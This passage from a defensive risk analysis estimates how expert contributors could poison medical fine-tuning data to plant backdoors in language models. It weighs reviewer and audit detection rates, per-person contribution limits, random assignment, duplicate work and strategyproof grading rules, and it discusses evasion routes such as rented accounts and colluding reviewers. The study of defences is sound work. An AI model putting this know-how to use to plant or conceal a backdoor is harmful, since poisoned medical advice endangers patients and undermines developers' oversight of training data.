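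The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the closest measurements are of automated detection. In Furukawa and Oprea's test, the AI judge caught 4% of the poisoned examples and the most accurate filter caught 39%. Experts reviewing data in their own field may do better, though poisoned examples written by another expert would also be harder to spot.

One or two confirmed poisoned examples could help find more. *SAGE* (2026) describes a method that searches for training images similar to ones already confirmed as poisoned. With two confirmed images and a balanced set of clean ones, it found most of the poison from three kinds of attack, though it also removed roughly 200 clean images. In another test it found about half of 250 poisoned images. The method may not work as well on medical advice, and the audit above has only a 3% chance of finding two poisoned examples. A supplier with a provenance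 log could start from one poisoned example and reread the other 49 from the same account.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. The last column uses the curve that Souly and colleagues fitted to their Llama results, for a dataset of 20,000.

| Change | Poisoned examples left | Chance that the audit finds one | Success rate of a simple backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 131 | 23% | 86% |
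| One contributor poisons 50 examples | 26 | 5% | 71% |
| Accomplice sees 20% of items | 150 | 26% | 86% |
| Honest reviewers stop 10% | 226 | 36% | 86% |
| Honest reviewers stop 90% | 36 | 7% | 82% |
| Auditors recognise 4% | 131 | 10% | 86% |
| Auditors recognise 39% | 131 | 64% | 86% |
| Audit covers 10% of the dataset | 131 | 73% | 86% |

Better review does little to stop a large attack. Even if honest reviewers stopped 90% of the poison, more than enough would remain for a simple backdoor, and the audit would have fewer poisoned examples to find. Auditing more examples, or recognising more of the poisoned ones among them, helps much more.

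The number of poisoned examples an attack needs matters even more than either of these. In the experiments on leaking credentials, the behaviour never took hold with fewer than 750. To get that many past reviewers who stop half, an attacker would need the full output of about 29 contributors, instead of one or two for a simple backdoor. The number needed can also vary. Clarke and colleagues warn that clean data can strengthen poison without an attacker planning it.

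Developers can also raise the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by training for fewer passes through the data. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports an attack that worked 92.8% of the time after ten passes but 21.4% after two. Stopping at two passes lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 4.5%. This is not a dependable defence for newer models, because the Llama models that learned a backdoor from about 50 examples made only one pass.

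### Whether 0.25% is too low or too high

The rate may be higher because researchers could flag only editors who had accepted unusually many bad papers. An editor who accepted only two would not stand out, and journals never retract most of the papers that experts suspect. People also admit to more fraud than anyone catches. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of American scientists in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career researchers said they had falsified data in the previous three years. According to *Misconduct in science and medicine*, a 2009 survey by Daniele Fanelli found that nearly 2% of medical researchers admitted to fabricating or altering data or results at least once.

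Some much higher figures measure other things. About 15% of the researchers in Fanelli's survey knew of fraud by colleagues, but several people can know about the same case. Some publishers suspect that up to one in seven submissions comes from a paper mill, but that is a share of papers, not people. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought, sold or ghostwritten papers, but that result reflects local pressure to publish.

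| Rate of compromised contributors | Expected among 400 | Chance of at least one | Chance of five or more, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 0.01 | 1% | Almost zero |
| 0.25% | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 0.5% | 2 | 87% | 5% |
| 2% | 8 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The argument for a lower rate is that experts have less motive to poison a dataset than to commit academic fraud. A fraudulent paper can earn its author a promotion, and an editor who accepts it may get a bribe or a favour. Poisoning a dataset earns nothing unless somebody pays for it, and most people who would fake a result to keep a job presumably don't want to make a chatbot give dangerous advice. Some of the flagged editors may also have been careless or unlucky in their subject rather than fraudulent.

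A poisoner rate of 0.0025% is more convincing than 0.25%. If 0.25% of experts were poisoners and each poisoned a whole batch, the inputs above would put a working backdoor in more than 40% of projects like this one. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence against a few careful backdoors, but it makes a backdoor rate that high hard to believe. The lower figure assumes that one in a hundred people who would commit career fraud would also sabotage a model, which is also a guess. At that rate, the chance of a poisoner on one project is about 1%, but a supplier that ran 100 such projects would again have a 63% chance of at least one poisoner.

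A base rate describes people who turn up by chance. It doesn't apply to a government or criminal group that deliberately places people on a project, because the group decides how many to place. To estimate its exposure to such a group, the supplier needs to know how many identities an attack takes and how hard each one is to get.

### A published analysis of health care

The closest published analysis is *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026). They reviewed 41 studies from 2019 to 2025 and applied the findings to insiders with routine access to hospital data, such as radiology technicians and records staff. They conclude from the literature that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a system, typically with a success rate of at least 60%, and that the number of poisoned examples matters more than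 their share of the training data.

That conclusion agrees with the fine-tuning experiments on simple backdoors, but the summary table behind it is unreliable in places. For the 2023 instruction-tuning paper, it lists attacks using 250 to 500 examples on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. Those numbers match the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. The analysis also cites Rando and Tramèr for the claim that an attacker needs to poison less than 1% of preference data, but they needed about 5% for a general backdoor.

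The rest of the analysis consists of eight hypothetical scenarios. Abtahi and colleagues give five medium confidence and three low confidence. In an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that the scenarios are not documented incidents and that the paper does not claim hospitals are under attack.

In the scenario most like expert data, an insider adds 100 to 200 biased gradings to a set of 1,000 to 5,000 and makes a clinical model favour certain drugs. Those gradings make up 2% to 20% of the data, compared with 1.25% for 250 examples in a set of 20,000. A hospital that adapts a model with a few thousand examples may well depend on a handful of people, so a single insider could supply a large part of the set. Another scenario needs 200 to 500 recruits who pose as patients for 12 to 18 months, which would be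 far harder to organise than five experts who each write 50 examples.

The widely repeated figure of six to 12 months, and sometimes years, for detection is an estimate "derived through expert judgment", according to the methods note for the scenarios. Nobody measured these delays, though the paper's summary lists them among the empirical findings. They are plausible, and the retractions for conflicts of interest took even longer, but a defender shouldn't plan on having six months' or a year's warning. Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models side by side and having clinicians investigate patterns of disagreement. They acknowledge that this method is untested, and it would reveal a backdoor only when a real patient's case happened to contain the trigger.

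### Limits on each person's share

The estimate already includes a limit of 50 examples per person. The next table changes only that limit, keeping the dataset at 20,000 examples and using the Llama curve again.

| Limit per person | Experts needed | Expected compromised at 0.25% | People needed for 250 poisoned examples | Lone poisoner's success if reviewers stop half | Lone poisoner's success if reviewers stop none |
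|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 80 | 0.2 | 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 50 | 400 | 1 | 5 | 71% | 86% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 13 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5 | 25 | 1% | 10% |

A lower limit on examples per person means hiring more people, so the project will probably include more compromised ones. But they can do less harm, because each contributes fewer examples than a backdoor needs. At ten examples per person, this protection mostly holds even if reviewers notice nothing.

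A low limit also makes an attacker take the risk of recruiting accomplices. If each person approached has a 10% chance of reporting the offer (an invented figure), an attacker who must approach four people has a 66% chance of going unreported, and one who must approach 24 has an 8% chance.

Learning theory supports counting people as well as examples. In the standard setting, someone who can corrupt a fixed share of the examples from a single source can stop any method from approaching the lowest possible error, however much data it gets. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, proved that a method can approach that error when the data comes from many sources, even if the attacker fully controls a fixed share of them. *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019) describes a practical method that compares each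 source with a small trusted dataset. The method still learned well when more than half of the data was corrupted or useless. But both results are about overall accuracy, which a backdoor barely affects, so a poisoner whose ordinary answers are good might look like a reliable source.

The drawbacks are cost and quality. The supplier has to verify and train 2,000 experts instead of 400, and people who write only ten examples get little practice. Rare specialties may not have enough experts at all. The limit must also apply to each person rather than each login, or somebody with 25 rented accounts can evade it. Even ten examples may not be safe, because the success rates come from one curve for randomly chosen poison, and well-chosen examples have worked in much smaller numbers.

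### Random assignment and duplicate work

Without random assignment, an accomplice might review all 250 poisoned examples and pass every one. Random assignment, which some AI conferences partly use, cuts the accomplice's share to 5% in a pool of 20 reviewers, and 131 poisoned examples get through. That is still enough for a simple backdoor to work. The greater benefit is that honest reviewers now see the suspects' work and reject some of it, and the supplier can count those rejections. Enlarging the pool to 100 reviewers adds little, since 126 examples would still get through.

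A second, independent reviewer would reduce the 131 to about 69 if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. They often won't be, because an answer that seems acceptable to one doctor may also seem acceptable to another.

The supplier could instead have two experts do the same task without seeing each other's work. Ordinary disagreement makes this less useful for gradings. Two physicians in *ClinAlign* disagreed on about 30% of examples, or 15 out of 50. To keep the risk of falsely flagging anyone among 400 people below 5%, the supplier would have to flag people only at 28 or more disagreements out of 50. A poisoner who disagreed with colleagues half the time would go unflagged about three-quarters of the time, even though the supplier had paid for every grading twice.

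Removing people who disagree can also distort the data. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often give answers without holding a settled opinion. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgements about values, and doctors are probably more consistent about drug doses, but many of the people such a filter removes will be honest.

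Averaging over more experts also doesn't correct an error they share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show mathematically that a bias common to many graders survives aggregation. They suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a bias, but this is a hypothesis they haven't yet measured. They also point out that the preference datasets available for study don't reliably identify the graders and often lack records of who received which task. Without that information, nobody could tell whether graders who make the same error are colluding or just tired.

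Duplicate work is more promising for written answers. If the trigger is a hospital's name and a second doctor answers the same question honestly, the model gets an example that directly contradicts the backdoor, which other clean data rarely provides. The benefit depends on the supplier choosing the questions and assigning them at random, because contributors who write their own questions can use a trigger that appears in no one else's. Nobody appears to have tested how many contradicting examples it takes to prevent a backdoor.

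### Grading rules that reward truthful reports

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's preference gradings. A rule for combining the gradings is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting what they prefer. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing rules are not strategyproof.

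A version of one of their examples has two doctors and two answers. The first doctor cares only about detail and the second only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on brevity. If both doctors are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to prefer A. If the first doctor pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their views on brevity cancel out. A's total then falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so the model learns to prefer B.

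In the worst case, one such person among many can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about standard RLHF. In its theoretical model, a grader whose choices reflect the strength of a preference always gains by exaggerating it.

A rule for combining grades is strategyproof if no grader can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k graders, any such rule can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable benefit, or 1/400 with 400 graders. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

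They therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates each grader's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses the model that does best under a cautious reading of those medians. Under some restrictive assumptions, the most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to

√(d / n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of gradings per person. With 50 gradings each and 50 or more features, the guarantee is close to worthless. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many gradings from each person, which conflicts with a low limit on contributions.

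A more basic problem is that strategyproof rules don't stop a poisoner who reports honestly. They make honesty the best policy for people who want the model to reflect their own preferences, and a poisoner may truthfully prefer that the model recommend a harmful drug. Using the median does help, because five extreme graders among 400 hardly move it. But the only three blood specialists on a project would hardly move it either, and their unusual opinions may be the ones worth paying for.

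Payment rules have a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum and output agreement, that use payments to encourage truthful answers when nobody can check them directly. These could well improve the work of careless or hurried people. But at the average pay per example in *ClinAlign*, an expert would earn about $108 for 50 examples, so a 20% bonus would add about $22. That won't deter someone with a serious reason to damage the model, and colluders could agree on their answers in advance and collect the bonus too.

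For the project described here, the supplier would do more good by spending the money on a lower limit per person and a second reviewer. With at most 20 examples per person, random assignment and two independent reviewers who each stop half of the poisoned examples, a lone contributor would get five or six through, and the Llama curve gives a success rate of about 1%. If each reviewer stopped only a tenth, about 16 would get through and the rate would be 37%. Lowering the limit to ten would then cut the rate to about 5%.
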